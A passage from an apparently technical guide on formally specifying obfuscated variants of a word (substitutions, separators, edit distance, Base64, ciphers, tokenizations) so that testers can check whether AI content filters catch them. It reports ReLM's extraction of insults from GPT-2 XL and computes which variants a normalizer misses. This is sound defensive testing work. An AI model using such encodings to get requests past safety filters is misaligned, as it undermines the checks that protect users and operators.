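Even the figure of 78 assumes that T_sep never puts a separator after the last letter. Because φ receives only the matched text, it cannot distinguish the last "a" from the others, and T_sep could also produce "banana." with a dot at the end. To exclude such strings, the tester can use a regular expression that also checks whether another letter follows, or delete them afterwards. Alternatively, T_sep could match two neighbouring letters and put the separator between them, but this would use up both letters, so neither could be substituted.

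| What a separator does | Strings | Is "8.anana" included? | Is "b.@nana" included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both neighbours free for substitution | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| Edits the letter before it, inside the word only | 78 | No | Yes |
| Edits the letter before it, also at the end of the word | 90 | No | Yes |
| Edits the letters on both sides | 66 | No | No |

All four readings fit the informal description of one substitution and one separator. If a filter misses only "8.anana", an auditor who uses the first reading reports one miss and an auditor who uses any of the others reports none. They could mistake this difference in specification for a disagreement about the filter.

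Zhang and colleagues forbid overlaps because their training method relies on each character taking part in only one transformation. A tester who just wants to send strings to a filter doesn't need this restriction. But adding a third transformation that substitutes a letter and inserts a separator after it would not restore the set of 88. Each transformation has its own limit, so the specification would also permit "8.4nana", which has two substitutions. The tester can instead restore the set by writing two specifications, one with the original pair of transformations and one with only the combined transformation, and taking every string that belongs to either. The second contributes exactly the ten missing strings.

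Raising the limits doesn't reproduce the regular expression's set of 13,122 strings either. With up to four substitutions and five separators inside the word, the semantics gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 2,700 strings, where each factor is the number of forms one letter can take. The other 10,422 strings all have a separator directly after a substituted letter.

Transformations therefore also apply only to the original text, not to each other's output. Zhang and colleagues combine a rule that replaces "nice" with "pleasant" and a rule that swaps neighbouring vowels. In "This house is nice", the second rule can turn "house" into "huose", but it can't swap the "ea" in "pleasant" because that word was not in the original. Chains of alterations, such as changing a letter and then encoding the result, need transducers, which the next section explains.

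Limiting the number of edits keeps the set of variants small only when the text is short. For a 56-word text, Zhang and colleagues count at most 68,002 strings with up to four deleted short words and two synonyms. For a 300-character text, they count 20,252,321,116 strings with up to four deleted characters and one typing error. A one-line specification can therefore define more prompts than anyone can send to a filter.

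### All strings within one edit

A tester using regular expressions and transformations has to think of every alteration in advance, whereas edit distance requires only a seed, an alphabet and a maximum number of edits. In *Fast string correction with Levenshtein automata*, Schulz and Mihov (2002) studied automata that accept every string within a given edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) of a word. They wanted to correct misspelled words quickly, but a tester can use the same automata to generate misspellings.

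The distance d has a short recursive definition. If one string is empty, d is the length of the other. If both strings begin with the same symbol, remove it from both, which leaves d unchanged. If they begin with different symbols a and b, and V and W are the remainders, then

d(aV, bW) = 1 + min{ d(V, W), d(aV, W), d(V, bW) }

The three possible edits are substituting one symbol for another, inserting a symbol and deleting one. "Bandana" and "banana" both start with "ban", and removing it leaves "dana" and "ana". Deleting the "d" makes these equal, so the edit distance is 1.

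The automaton keeps track of two numbers, i for the position in the seed and e for the number of edits so far. *Towards Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems* (2018) lays these states out as a grid. For "banana" and a maximum distance of 1, i runs from 0 to 6 and e is 0 or 1, which makes 14 states. From the state (i, e), the automaton can move in four ways:

- **Match:** read the next letter of the seed and go to (i + 1, e).
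- **Substitution:** read some other letter and go to (i + 1, e + 1).
- **Insertion:** read any letter and go to (i, e + 1).
- **Deletion:** read nothing and go to (i + 1, e + 1).

The automaton accepts a string if it can reach i = 6 by the end without exceeding the maximum number of edits. On "bandana", it matches "ban" to reach (3, 0), treats the "d" as an insertion and moves to (3, 1), then matches "ana" and finishes at (6, 1). On "papaya", the first "p" uses up the only edit, so the automaton has no legal move at the second "p". Without the insertion and deletion moves, the automaton accepts only strings of the same length as the seed, which suits a specification that permits only substitutions.

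This grid often allows more than one move for the same letter. Schulz and Mihov showed how to build an equivalent automaton with exactly one next state per letter. For a fixed maximum distance, the build time grows linearly with the length of the word.

Over the 26 lowercase letters, "banana" has 333 strings within distance 1:

| Edit | Calculation | Strings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | banana |
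| Substitution | 6 × 25 | 150 | bamana |
| Deletion | one per run | 6 | bnana |
| Insertion | 1 + 7 × 25 | 176 | bananna |

The figures for substitution and insertion follow from general formulas in Pi and Zhang (2025), *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls*. For a word of n letters over an alphabet of q symbols, one insertion yields 1 + (n + 1)(q − 1) different strings. For a six-letter word and a 26-letter alphabet, this gives 176, six fewer than the 182 combinations of position and letter, because inserting an "n" before or after an existing "n" produces the same string, and this duplication occurs once for each of the six letters.

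*On the Maximum Size of Codes Under the Damerau-Levenshtein Metric* (2025) explains that the number of distinct strings made by deleting one symbol equals the number of runs, or unbroken stretches of one symbol, in the original string. The word "banana" has six runs because no two neighbouring letters are equal, so deleting one letter can give six different strings. The misspelling "bananna" has seven letters but also gives six strings, because deleting either letter of "nn" has the same result.

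### Too wide and too narrow

Most of the 333 strings are plausible typing errors, but the set also includes "bandana". Edit distance can't distinguish it from "bananas", because both add one letter to "banana". Raising the maximum distance to 2 adds "cabana" and "havana", and two insertions alone produce 17,701 different strings.

The same set omits variants that anyone can read. Once lowercased, "B4n4n4" is three substitutions away from "banana", and "b-a-n-a-n-a" is five insertions away. Both also contain characters outside the lowercase alphabet, so the tester has to enlarge the alphabet as well as the distance. With the 95 printable ASCII characters, even a maximum distance of 1 gives 1,230 strings.

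Raising the maximum distance soon admits unrelated words. A limit of 3 admits "b4n4n4", but "papaya" is also three substitutions away from "banana". The most heavily altered of the 13,122 strings, such as "8.@-n.4-n.@", are at distance 9. Every string of up to nine characters, including "chocolate", is also within that distance of "banana". No single limit can include the readable variants and exclude the other foods, because edit distance counts replacing "a" with "4" the same as replacing "n" with "p".

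Changing the list of basic edits helps in some cases. "Bnaana" is two edits away under the standard definition but one if swapping neighbouring letters counts as a single edit, which would add five strings to the 333. Schulz and Mihov also built automata for merging two symbols into one and splitting one into two, which they needed to correct errors in scanned text. Two of the alterations that Wang and colleagues found in toxic messages are of this kind, including "vv" for "w".

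Excluding other dictionary words removes many of the wrong inclusions, and automata can find these words quickly. Schulz and Mihov store the dictionary as an automaton and run it in parallel with the edit-distance automaton. Any string that both accept is a dictionary word close to the seed. On a Pentium III processor from around 1999, their fastest method took about 0.4 milliseconds on average to find all the words within distance 1 in a Bulgarian dictionary of 870,000 entries. A tester can review these words and subtract the unwanted ones from the specification. The remaining strings still need checking, because a string can have another meaning without being in the dictionary, for instance as a surname or a brand.

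### ReLM and the search for near matches

Kuchnik and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built ReLM, an early use of these tools on language models. They designed it to test what a model can generate, but it also shows what happens when a test goes beyond exact wording. In their first example, which tests for George Washington's date of birth, a regular expression covers all dates of the form month, day and year, whereas a multiple-choice question would offer only a few. ReLM ranked these dates by the probability that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, assigned to each. July 4, 1732 ranked first, and the correct date, February 22, was among the top ten.

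ReLM converts the regular expression in a query into an automaton over characters and, if the user wants, widens it to include every string within one edit of a match. It then converts the result into an automaton over the model's tokens. One string can correspond to several token sequences. For example, GPT-2 can represent "The" as the whole word, as three separate letters, as "T" and "he", or as "Th" and "e". ReLM then follows the automaton's paths through the model and abandons a path when its next token is not among the k most likely ones. This leaves the strings that match the pattern and that the model can produce under this rule.

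Kuchnik and colleagues used regular expressions and edit distance to look for toxic output. They searched the first file of the Pile, a large collection of training text, for six strong insults and found 2,807 matches. In the first experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL the text leading up to an insult and checked whether the insult could follow when each token had to be among the model's 40 most likely choices. The baseline query accepted only the insult's exact wording in its standard tokenization. The wider query also accepted any text within one edit of the insult and any alternative tokenization. It covered more than 150 prompts in five hours.

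The wider query succeeded on 91% of the prompts, while the baseline succeeded on 27% of the same prompts and 37% of the full dataset. The paper's headline claim of 2.5 times as many successes fits the 37% rate, while the 27% rate gives a factor of about 3.4. Either way, a search for exact matches missed most of what the model could produce. The gain came from edits and alternative tokens together, so a tester can't tell from the 91% figure how much spelling contributed.

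In the second experiment, ReLM tried to extract the whole sentence without a prompt and counted up to 1,000 results per sentence. In four hours, it extracted 6,616 instances from the 2,807 sentences, or 2.4 per sentence, which was 93 times the baseline's rate. This factor is harder to interpret because the researchers counted sequences of tokens, so the same text could count several times. They also report that most of the extra results were edited versions of longer strings, and longer strings have more variants within one edit. "Banana" has 333 strings within one edit, while "give me a recipe for banana bread", over lowercase letters and the space, has 1,777. One long sentence that the model can produce may therefore add hundreds of near-identical results to the total.

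Some results were also false positives. In one case, a single edit turned an insult into "witch", an example of the "bandana" problem in a real experiment. Kuchnik and colleagues found such cases by reading examples, but don't report how common they were.

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The queries also need access to a model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Testing a filter doesn't require these probabilities, because the tester can generate strings from the character automaton, send them to the filter and record its verdicts. Later work uses similar sets of strings to train filters and to prove that a filter gives the same verdict on every string in a set.

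### Choosing a notation

| | Regular expression | Transformations with limits | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the "banana" set | 13,122 | 78 | 333 |
| Wrong inclusions | Few, if the tester chose the alternatives well | Few, for the same reason | Other words, such as "bandana" |
| Readable variants it omits | Anything unlisted, such as "bananna" | Also anything beyond the limits, such as "b4n4n4" | Heavily altered forms, such as "b-a-n-a-n-a" |
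| What an auditor has to check | Every symbol in the pattern | Predicates, replacements, limits and the overlap rule | Alphabet, distance and the strings themselves |

Edit distance is the easiest to state but the hardest to audit. Anyone can check that the limit is 1, but a reviewer has to examine the set's members to learn whether it contains "bandana". A short regular expression shows the tester's decisions, so if `[a@4]` is wrong, a reviewer can point to the symbol that should be removed. Transformations with limits are easier to read than a long expression and can apply to many seeds without rewriting. However, the formula doesn't show their semantics, so a reviewer may guess them wrongly.

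The notations cover different alterations, so a tester can combine them. The regular expression matches 13,122 strings, and the edit-distance set over lowercase letters contains 333. Only "banana" is in both, so the combined set has 13,122 + 333 − 1 = 13,454 strings before the tester subtracts other dictionary words. Unions and differences of regular languages are regular, so software can turn the combined specification into a single automaton and count its strings. The tester still needs to check the filter's verdict on each part separately, because a sample from the combined set would consist almost entirely of strings with digits, symbols and separators, and would probably contain few typing errors.

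Whatever the notation, the published specification should include the alphabet, the total number of strings, and a few examples just inside and just outside the set. For the version with one substitution and one separator, "8.anana", "b.@nana" and "banana." would be good examples. A second auditor whose program generates 88 strings instead of the specified 78 can then find the discrepancy before testing any filter.

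## Describing encodings and chains of alterations with transducers

The regular expression for "banana" describes the variants of one word. A rule such as "encode the whole message in Base64" applies to any text, so specifying it means pairing every possible seed with its variants. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that defines such pairs. Transducers can also apply one rule to the output of another, which Zhang and colleagues' transformations cannot do.

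### Automata that write

*Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland et al., 2026) defines a transducer as a tuple (S, X, Y, I, F, T). As in an automaton, S is the set of states, I the start states and F the accepting (final) states. X and Y are the input and output alphabets. T is a set of transitions, each with a current state, an input symbol x, an output symbol y and a next state.

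A transition is usually labeled x:y, which means "read x and write y". Either side may be ε, the empty string, so ε:y inserts y and x:ε deletes x. The transducer relates one string to another if some path from a start state to an accepting state reads the first and writes the second. Several paths can read the same seed and write different strings, so one seed can have many variants.

The rule "each a may become 4" needs only one state, which is both the start and an accepting state. Its transitions are a:a, a:4, and a copying transition such as b:b for every other character. One of its paths through "banana" looks like this:

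| Read | b | a | n | a | n | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | b | 4 | n | a | n | 4 |

So ("banana", "b4nan4") is in the relation. As with the choice between Latin and Cyrillic letters, "banana" has eight outputs, including itself, and "Give me a recipe for banana bread" has 32. The same transducer handles both seeds.

To allow at most one substitution, the tester adds a second state. The transition a:4 leads from the first state to the second, where every transition only copies. The seed "banana" then has four outputs. If the tester instead keeps one state and deletes a:a, every seed has exactly one output, which for "banana" is "b4n4n4". A transducer that gives each seed at most one output is called single-valued, or functional.

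### Images, chains and inverses

A tester usually wants the variants of a whole set of seeds. For a relation R and a language L, the image R(L) is the set of all outputs that R allows for strings in L. Filiot, Jecker and colleagues (2016), in *On Equivalence and Uniformisation Problems for Finite Transducers*, write it as

R(L) = ⋃ R(u), taken over all u in L

If L is regular, its image is regular too. To construct the image, the program uses composition, which joins two transducers into one. A pair (x, z) belongs to the composition of T₁ and T₂ if, for some string y, T₁ can turn x into y and T₂ can turn y into z. The program makes a state for each pair of states, one from each machine, and adds a transition wherever T₁ writes the symbol that T₂ reads, so it doesn't have to list the intermediate strings. If T₁ writes ε or T₂ reads ε, that machine can move while the other stays in its current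 state.

Cognetta and Okazaki treat an ordinary automaton as a transducer that copies every string it accepts. To find the variants of "banana", a program composes the word's seven-state automaton with the one-state substitution rule and then deletes the input labels. The resulting automaton has seven states, and the tester can count and generate its strings as before.

Composition also produces "8.anana", which Zhang and colleagues' overlap rule excluded. If a two-state transducer makes at most one substitution and a four-state transducer then inserts at most one separator inside the word, their composition has at most 2 × 4 = 8 states and turns "banana" into all 88 strings of the informal reading. Similarly, one transducer can replace "nice" with "pleasant", and another can then swap its first two vowels to produce "plaesant".

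The order of the rules can change the result. For example, the substitution that always replaces "a" with "4" turns "banana" into "b4n4n4", and a cipher that moves each letter one place along the alphabet and leaves digits alone then turns that into "c4o4o4". If the cipher comes first, the word becomes "cbobob", which has no "a" left to replace. The notation for composition also varies between papers. Cognetta and Okazaki write T₁ ∘ T₂ when T₁ acts first, while Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, write T₂ ∘ T₁ for the same chain. A specification should therefore state the order in words.

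A program inverts a transducer by swapping the input and output on every transition. The inverse relation always exists, but it may give several outputs for one input. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use a transducer that lowercases text. It maps four strings (AB, Ab, aB and ab) to "ab", and it would likewise map 2⁶ = 64 strings to "banana". A tester who already has a lowercasing transducer can invert it to specify changes of case.

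If a rule loses information, its inverse lists every possible original. For example, replacing every "a" with "4" turns "4 bananas" into "4 b4n4n4s". Each of the four 4s could have been a "4" or an "a", so the inverse returns 2⁴ = 16 candidates.

### Base64 as a transducer

A byte has eight bits, but a Base64 character represents only six, so every three bytes become four characters. The encoder splits the input's bits into groups of six and looks up each group's value in a table: 0 to 25 are the uppercase letters, 26 to 51 the lowercase letters, 52 to 61 the digits, 62 is "+" and 63 is "/".

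A transducer that reads one byte at a time has to keep the bits that don't yet fill a group:

- With no bits left over, it reads eight, writes one character and keeps two bits.
- With two bits left over, it has ten after the next byte, writes one character and keeps four bits.
- With four bits left over, it has twelve after the next byte, writes two characters and keeps none.

Each possible content of this memory needs its own state. There is one state for no bits, 2² = 4 for two bits and 2⁴ = 16 for four bits, so the transducer has 21 states. No two of them can be merged, because the same next byte would then have to produce two different outputs.

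At the end of the text, if two bits are left over, the encoder adds four zeros and writes the resulting character followed by "==". If four bits are left over, it adds two zeros and writes the character followed by a single "=". The definition in *Approximate Problems for Finite Transducers* (Filiot, Jecker and colleagues, 2025) suits this case because it allows a transition to write several symbols and includes a final output function that assigns closing text to each accepting state. Under the stricter definition at the start of this section, the encoder would need extra states to write the second character and the padding.

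Here is the run on "banana", whose three different letters have the bytes 01100010 (b), 01100001 (a) and 01101110 (n):

| Letter read | Bits kept from before | Groups of six | Written | Bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | none | 011000 | Y | 10 |
| a | 10 | 100110 | m | 0001 |
| n | 0001 | 000101, 101110 | Fu | none |
| a | none | 011000 | Y | 01 |
| n | 01 | 010110 | W | 1110 |
| a | 1110 | 111001, 100001 | 5h | none |

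The output is "YmFuYW5h", with no padding because no bits are left. "Bananas" in small letters has a seventh byte and becomes "YmFuYW5hcw==".

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues built a transducer that translates DNA into amino acids, three letters at a time. Like the Base64 encoder, it has 21 states, because it must store up to two letters from an alphabet of four (1 + 4 + 16 = 21). It has 84 transitions, four for each state. The Base64 encoder has 21 × 256 = 5,376, because each state needs a transition for every possible byte.

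Symbolic transducers avoid this long list by labeling each transition with a condition on the input and a function that computes the output, so one transition can cover all 256 bytes. *The power of symbolic automata and transducers* (D'Antoni and Veanes, 2017) mentions proving complex Base64 and UTF encoders correct as one use of this technique.

### One word, three encoded forms

A filter might search encoded requests for "YmFuYW5h", which is "banana" in Base64. It would find this string in the encoding of "Give me a recipe for banana bread", because 21 bytes come before "banana" and 21 is a multiple of three. But if the user adds "Please " at the start, 28 bytes come before the word. The encoder then reaches the "b" with two bits left over, so the same six letters produce different characters.

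| Bytes before the word, divided by three | Example | In Base64 | Characters that depend only on "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remainder | "banana" | YmFuYW5h | YmFuYW5h |
| Remainder 1 | " banana" (with a leading space) | IGJhbmFuYQ== | JhbmFuY |
| Remainder 2 | "a banana" | YSBiYW5hbmE= | iYW5hbm |

When there is a remainder, the word's first and last bits each share a character with the adjacent text, so only the seven characters in between are fixed. A search for encoded text needs all three patterns, and each change of case in the original word produces a new set of three. Positions are counted in bytes, so one Cyrillic letter earlier in the prompt also shifts everything after it.

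A program can work out these patterns for the tester. The texts that contain "banana" form a regular language, and their image under the Base64 transducer is regular too. The program can therefore build one automaton that accepts the Base64 encoding of every text that contains the word, in any position.

The order of operations matters even more with encodings, because only substituting before encoding reliably produces text that an assistant could decode. Replacing "a" with "4" in "banana" before encoding gives "b4n4n4" and then "YjRuNG40", which decodes exactly to "b4n4n4". If the substitution comes after the encoding, "YmFuYW5h" stays as it is, since it has no lowercase "a". The encoded form of "kiwi" is "a2l3aQ==", and replacing each "a" with "4" changes the bits of its first and last letters, so a standard decoder no longer returns "kiwi".

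A transducer that applies Base64 twice needs at most 21 × 21 = 441 states, and in principle a transducer can apply any fixed number of layers. However, no transducer can implement the rule "apply Base64 any number of times". From "banana", this rule would produce strings of 6, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 44 and more characters, and the gaps between these lengths grow without limit. An automaton that accepts infinitely many strings must contain a loop, and repeating the loop adds the same number of characters each time, so the gaps between the lengths it accepts cannot keep growing. The tester therefore has to set a maximum number of layers.

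### Tokenizers as transducers

A language model's tokenizer is another encoding, which turns characters into tokens. In *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, Koo, Liu and He (2024) first build a transducer for the reverse, which reads tokens and writes characters. Each token in the vocabulary has a path that leaves the root state, writes the token's characters one by one and returns to the root. Tokens that start with the same characters can share the start of their paths.

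For the toy vocabulary of a, b, n, s, ba, na, ban and bana, this machine has five states and twelve transitions. Real ones are much larger. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues report these sizes for their token-to-byte transducers:

| Model | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 75,723 | 125,979 |
| Phi-4 | 115,244 | 215,593 |
| Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.1-8B | 176,990 | 305,244 |

Size depends on the vocabulary, not the number of parameters, so the transducers for the two Llama models are equally large. Transducers for rules that depend on context can be far smaller. The same researchers built one with 479 states and 26,962 transitions for a standard way of dividing English into words, which uses rules such as "insert a separator before a comma unless a digit follows".

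The inverse of a token-to-character transducer gives all the token sequences that spell a text. With the toy vocabulary, "banana" has twelve, including bana + na, ban + a + na, and six single letters. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues point out that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. Below the level of tokens, one visible character can also be encoded in several ways. Their example is "î", which Unicode can represent as a single character or as an "i" followed by a separate circumflex. The two forms have different bytes, so a tokenizer that doesn't first unify them will usually produce different tokens.

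A real tokenizer produces only one of the twelve sequences. Cognetta and Okazaki show that a transducer can produce the same sequence for both MaxMatch and byte-pair encoding. The result is surprising for byte-pair encoding because its merges don't proceed from left to right, while a transducer reads from left to right with a fixed amount of memory. They also prove that converting a character pattern into the tokenizer's own token sequences takes time polynomial in the size of the pattern and the vocabulary.

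When someone types a prompt, the tokenizer chooses the token sequence, so a character-level specification is enough for a filter that receives text. Other token sequences for the same text matter if a service accepts token IDs directly, or if the filter checks an assistant's answer token by token, since a model can generate "banana" in an unusual split.

Converting a specification to tokens also loses any string that the vocabulary has no tokens to spell, as Koo and colleagues explain. The toy vocabulary has no "4", so the conversion would silently drop "b4nana" from the test. A vocabulary that includes all 256 single bytes avoids this. For any other vocabulary, the tester should compare the number of strings before and after the conversion.

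### Rules that need too much memory

Like other automata, a transducer stores only its current state, and some simple instructions need more memory than any fixed number of states can provide.

No transducer can duplicate arbitrary text, and this is the easiest case to prove. A transducer always maps a regular language to a regular language. A rule that turns every string u into uu would map the set of all strings, which is regular, to the set of all doubled strings, which isn't, because an automaton would have to store a first half of any length to compare it with the second.

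A different argument shows that no transducer can reverse every string. Suppose one could, and its input is a long run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. If the runs are longer than its number of states, it must enter a loop while reading the a's and another while reading the b's. Going round the first loop once more adds only a's to the input, so it must add only a's to the output. Likewise, the second loop must write b's. The transducer therefore writes some a's before some b's, but the reversed string has all its b's first.

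Filiot and colleagues (2025) show that a transducer can move just the last letter of its input to the front. It has a separate path for each possible last letter. Each path writes its letter first, copies the rest, and accepts only if the input ends with that letter. For "banana", only the path for "a" succeeds, and it writes "abanan". A transducer with just one possible move at each step can't do this, because it would have to write the first letter before reading the last one. In ordinary automata, by contrast, a program can always remove the choice between moves without changing the language.

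The limits on duplication and reversal apply to text of unbounded length. *Untwisting two-way transducers in elementary time* (2017) points out that a one-way transducer can duplicate each input if the set of possible inputs is finite. A tester with one seed can list the pair ("banana", "ananab"). The program can also reverse a whole regular set of variants by turning around every arrow in the automaton and exchanging the start and accepting states. For the 13,122 forms of "banana", this gives an automaton that accepts the 13,122 reversed forms but doesn't record which original each one came from.

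Two-way transducers, which can move back and forth over the input, can reverse and duplicate text of any length. In *From Two-Way to One-Way Finite State Transducers*, Filiot, Gauwin and colleagues (2013) note that automata that only accept or reject, by contrast, gain no power from moving in both directions. They also proved that an algorithm can decide whether a function defined by a two-way transducer has a one-way equivalent. *One-way definability of two-way word transducers* (2017) gives an algorithm that builds the one-way machine in triply exponential time, so it is unlikely to be practical for large specifications.

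The difficulty with letter ciphers is the size of the transducer. A cipher with one fixed key needs one state, whose transitions for a shift by one are a:b, b:c and so on up to z:a. Covering all 26 possible shifts takes 26 states, one per shift, with no transitions between them. If any letter can stand for any other, there are 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. A transducer that covers all of them needs states that record which letters have already been replaced and how, because every "a" in a message must become the same letter. There are finitely many such states, but too many for any computer to store.

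The set is manageable for a single short seed. "Banana" has three different letters, so the keys produce 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 strings. One of them is "rococo", an art style, which a recipe filter should allow. Without the key, nobody can tell which string was the original. A specification should therefore name the permitted keys or require the prompt to include the key.

### Questions that a program can answer

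Suppose two auditors each write a transducer for the same English instructions. They may want to know whether a particular string is a variant, whether a transducer produces any output, and whether their two transducers agree.

A membership test checks whether a transducer can turn a given seed into a suspected variant. A program composes an automaton for the seed, the transducer, and an automaton for the variant, then looks for a path from a start state to an accepting state. The same search on the transducer alone tests for emptiness, which means checking whether the transducer defines any pairs. Checking whether a transducer is single-valued takes polynomial time, according to Filiot and colleagues' 2025 paper.

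Two transducers are equivalent if they define exactly the same pairs. Whether an algorithm can always decide this correctly depends on the kind of transducer. Equivalence is decidable for single-valued transducers, including those for Base64, fixed ciphers and any chain of them. It is also decidable for single-valued two-way transducers, but *Equivalence of finite-valued streaming string transducers is decidable* (2019) reports that the problem is then PSPACE-complete. No known algorithm for such problems is fast in every case.

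Filiot and colleagues explain in their 2016 paper that transducer equivalence is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair, even if the alphabet has only one letter. They list two large classes of transducers for which equivalence is decidable. The first contains transducers with a fixed maximum number of outputs per seed. The rule "each a may become 4" is outside this class because a longer text can have more a's and so more outputs. The rule belongs to the second class, which includes relations that replace symbols one for one. Two auditors can therefore check whether their substitution rules are equivalent on all possible texts. They may lose this guarantee if a rule allows optional insertions and deletions.

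The problem does not arise for a fixed list of seeds, because the variants of each seed form a regular language and equality of regular languages is decidable. The program should compare the sets seed by seed, since comparing only the combined set of variants can miss a serious error. For example, if one rule leaves "banana" and "papaya" unchanged and another swaps them, both rules produce the same two strings, but the second changes the request.

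Henzinger and colleagues studied whether a small change in a transducer's input always leads to a proportionally small change in its output. In Base64, replacing one byte changes at most two characters, but inserting one at the front can change nearly the whole encoded text. A limit on the number of typing errors therefore has a different effect before encoding than after. No general algorithm can decide whether a transducer keeps output changes proportionally small, even if the transducer is deterministic. Henzinger and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for single-valued transducers that write exactly one symbol for each symbol they read.

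### Specifications written as ordinary code

Testers often write transformations in a general programming language instead. *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a language embedded in Python whose string transformations can carry out arbitrary computation. Such code can reverse, duplicate or translate text, or look words up in a dictionary, using as much memory as the computer has.

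The drawback is that a program can no longer answer general questions about the rule. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can tell, for arbitrary code, whether it ever turns "banana" into "bandana". A checker that could do this could also determine whether any program P finishes. We would write a transformation that first runs P and then returns "bandana", so that it produces "bandana" exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes.

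| Question | Transducers | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Is this string a variant of this seed? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Does the rule produce any variant? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Does every seed have at most one variant? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Do two single-valued rules agree on all seeds? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Do two general rules agree on all seeds? | Undecidable | Undecidable |

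"Undecidable" means that no method works for every rule. An auditor can still prove many facts about a particular ten-line function by reading it, but the proof takes skill and each function needs its own.

A restricted language can keep the convenience of code and still let tools answer questions about its programs automatically. Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues (2010), in *BEK*, designed one for sanitizers, the functions that web applications use to make untrusted text safe. It can express real sanitizers from Internet Explorer and a Google framework, and a program translates it into symbolic transducers. Small additions to such a language can make automatic answers impossible. If a symbolic transducer gains registers, which store values as it reads, most questions about it become undecidable, including, according to *Equivalence of Extended Symbolic Finite Transducers* (2013), whether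 it defines any input-output pairs at all.

Sometimes a tester needs a step that no transducer can perform, such as translation by a language model. In practice, the tester can run the code for that step once on a fixed list of seeds, with a time limit, and save every output with its seed. The saved outputs are a finite set, so the tester can pass them to a Base64 transducer like any other specification. The result applies only to those seeds, so the tester has to run the code again for any new seed.

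## Checking a filter against every variant

If a filter follows fixed rules, a program can check it against all 13,122 forms of "banana" without sending it any prompts. The program computes the set of variants that the filter misses, and if that set is empty, the rules block every variant. This works only for rules that automata and transducers can describe. A trained classifier or guard model needs other methods, which usually give weaker guarantees or take more computation.

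### Computing the misses

Let V be the set of variants, N the normalizer and B the blocked language, which contains all the strings that the filter's rules match. The filter normalizes a string x and allows it if N(x) is not in B. If the correct verdict for every variant is "block", the set of misses is

M = V ∩ N⁻¹(Bᶜ)

The complement Bᶜ contains every string outside B, and N⁻¹(Bᶜ) contains every string that N turns into one of those. The formula assumes that N returns exactly one output for each input. If the real normalizer crashes on some strings, the tester has to find out whether the filter then blocks or allows them.

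If V and B are regular and N is a transducer, M is regular too. A program builds its automaton in three steps:

1. Start with an automaton for B that has exactly one next state for every state and symbol. Exchange its accepting and non-accepting states, so that it accepts Bᶜ.
2. Compose N with this automaton and delete the output labels. The result accepts exactly the strings that the filter allows.
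3. Run the result in parallel with the automaton for V, and accept a string only if both accept it.

If the final automaton has a path from its start to an accepting state, the labels along that path spell out a missed variant. A search that tries shorter paths first returns one of the shortest missed variants, which an engineer can then test on the real filter.

Suppose the filter compares the normalized word with "banana" and blocks only an exact match. The automaton for B needs eight states: seven to count the letters matched so far, and one for strings that can no longer match. The automaton for V has twelve states, and a normalizer that only replaces or deletes single characters has one, so the program has to search at most 12 × 1 × 8 = 96 states. Here are the results as the operator adds rules to the normalizer:

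| Normalizer | Variants caught | Misses | A shortest miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13,121 | 8anana |
| Map @ and 4 to a, delete dots | 1 × 27 × 32 = 864 | 12,258 | 8anana |
| Also map 8 to b | 2 × 27 × 32 = 1,728 | 11,394 | b-anana |
| Also delete hyphens | 2 × 27 × 243 = 13,122 | 0 | none |

The three factors count the forms of the first letter, the forms of the three a's, and the separator patterns that the normalizer can undo. Deleting hyphens adds 11,394 strings because 211 of the 243 separator patterns contain a hyphen. But the number of strings a rule adds depends on when the operator introduces it. If the hyphen rule had come before the rule for 8, each would have added thousands of strings.

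The same three steps work for whole prompts if the tester puts "Give me a recipe for " before each string in V and " bread" after it, and lets B contain every text that includes "banana".

An empty M is a proof about the automata, so it applies to the deployed filter only if the automata describe that filter correctly. For example, the real code may cut off long prompts. Many regular-expression libraries also let a pattern refer back to text already matched, and such patterns can describe languages that are not regular. A tester should therefore send a sample of strings to the real filter and compare its verdicts with the predicted ones.

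### What the rules do to harmless text

The last normalizer in the table catches every variant, but it also turns "Bake for 48 minutes" into "Bake for ab minutes" and "1.5 kg of flour" into "15 kg of flour". These changes matter only if they affect the filter's verdict, as long as nothing else reads the normalized text. If the operator also passes that text to the assistant, the user gets an answer about ten times as much flour, so the assistant should receive the original.

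Some of the changes do affect the verdict. The question "Is it spelled b-a-n-a-n-a?" passes a plain word list, but the filter blocks it once the normalizer deletes hyphens. An operator who wants to catch "b a n a n a" might also delete spaces and ignore capitals. The filter then blocks "In Durban Ana works as a baker", because "Durban Ana" becomes "durbanana", which contains "banana".

The automata can find such cases before users do. If H is a collection of harmless texts, the set H ∩ Bᶜ ∩ N⁻¹(B) contains the texts that the filter blocks only because of the normalizer. A later section covers how to measure the frequency of these false positives in real traffic.

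A narrower rule damages less ordinary text but catches fewer variants. Suppose the normalizer deletes dots and hyphens only if they separate every letter of a word. It then leaves "sugar-free" and "1.5" intact, but the filter misses "b-anana". With the same letter substitutions as before, the filter catches the 54 variants without separators and the 1,728 with separators in all five gaps, or 1,782 of 13,122 in total. Whether the other 11,340 matter depends on how likely people are to write them, which the formula does not specify.

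### Unicode normalization and skeletons

The example has only a few substitutes for each letter, but Unicode has thousands of look-alike characters. Two Unicode Consortium standards provide ready-made mappings.

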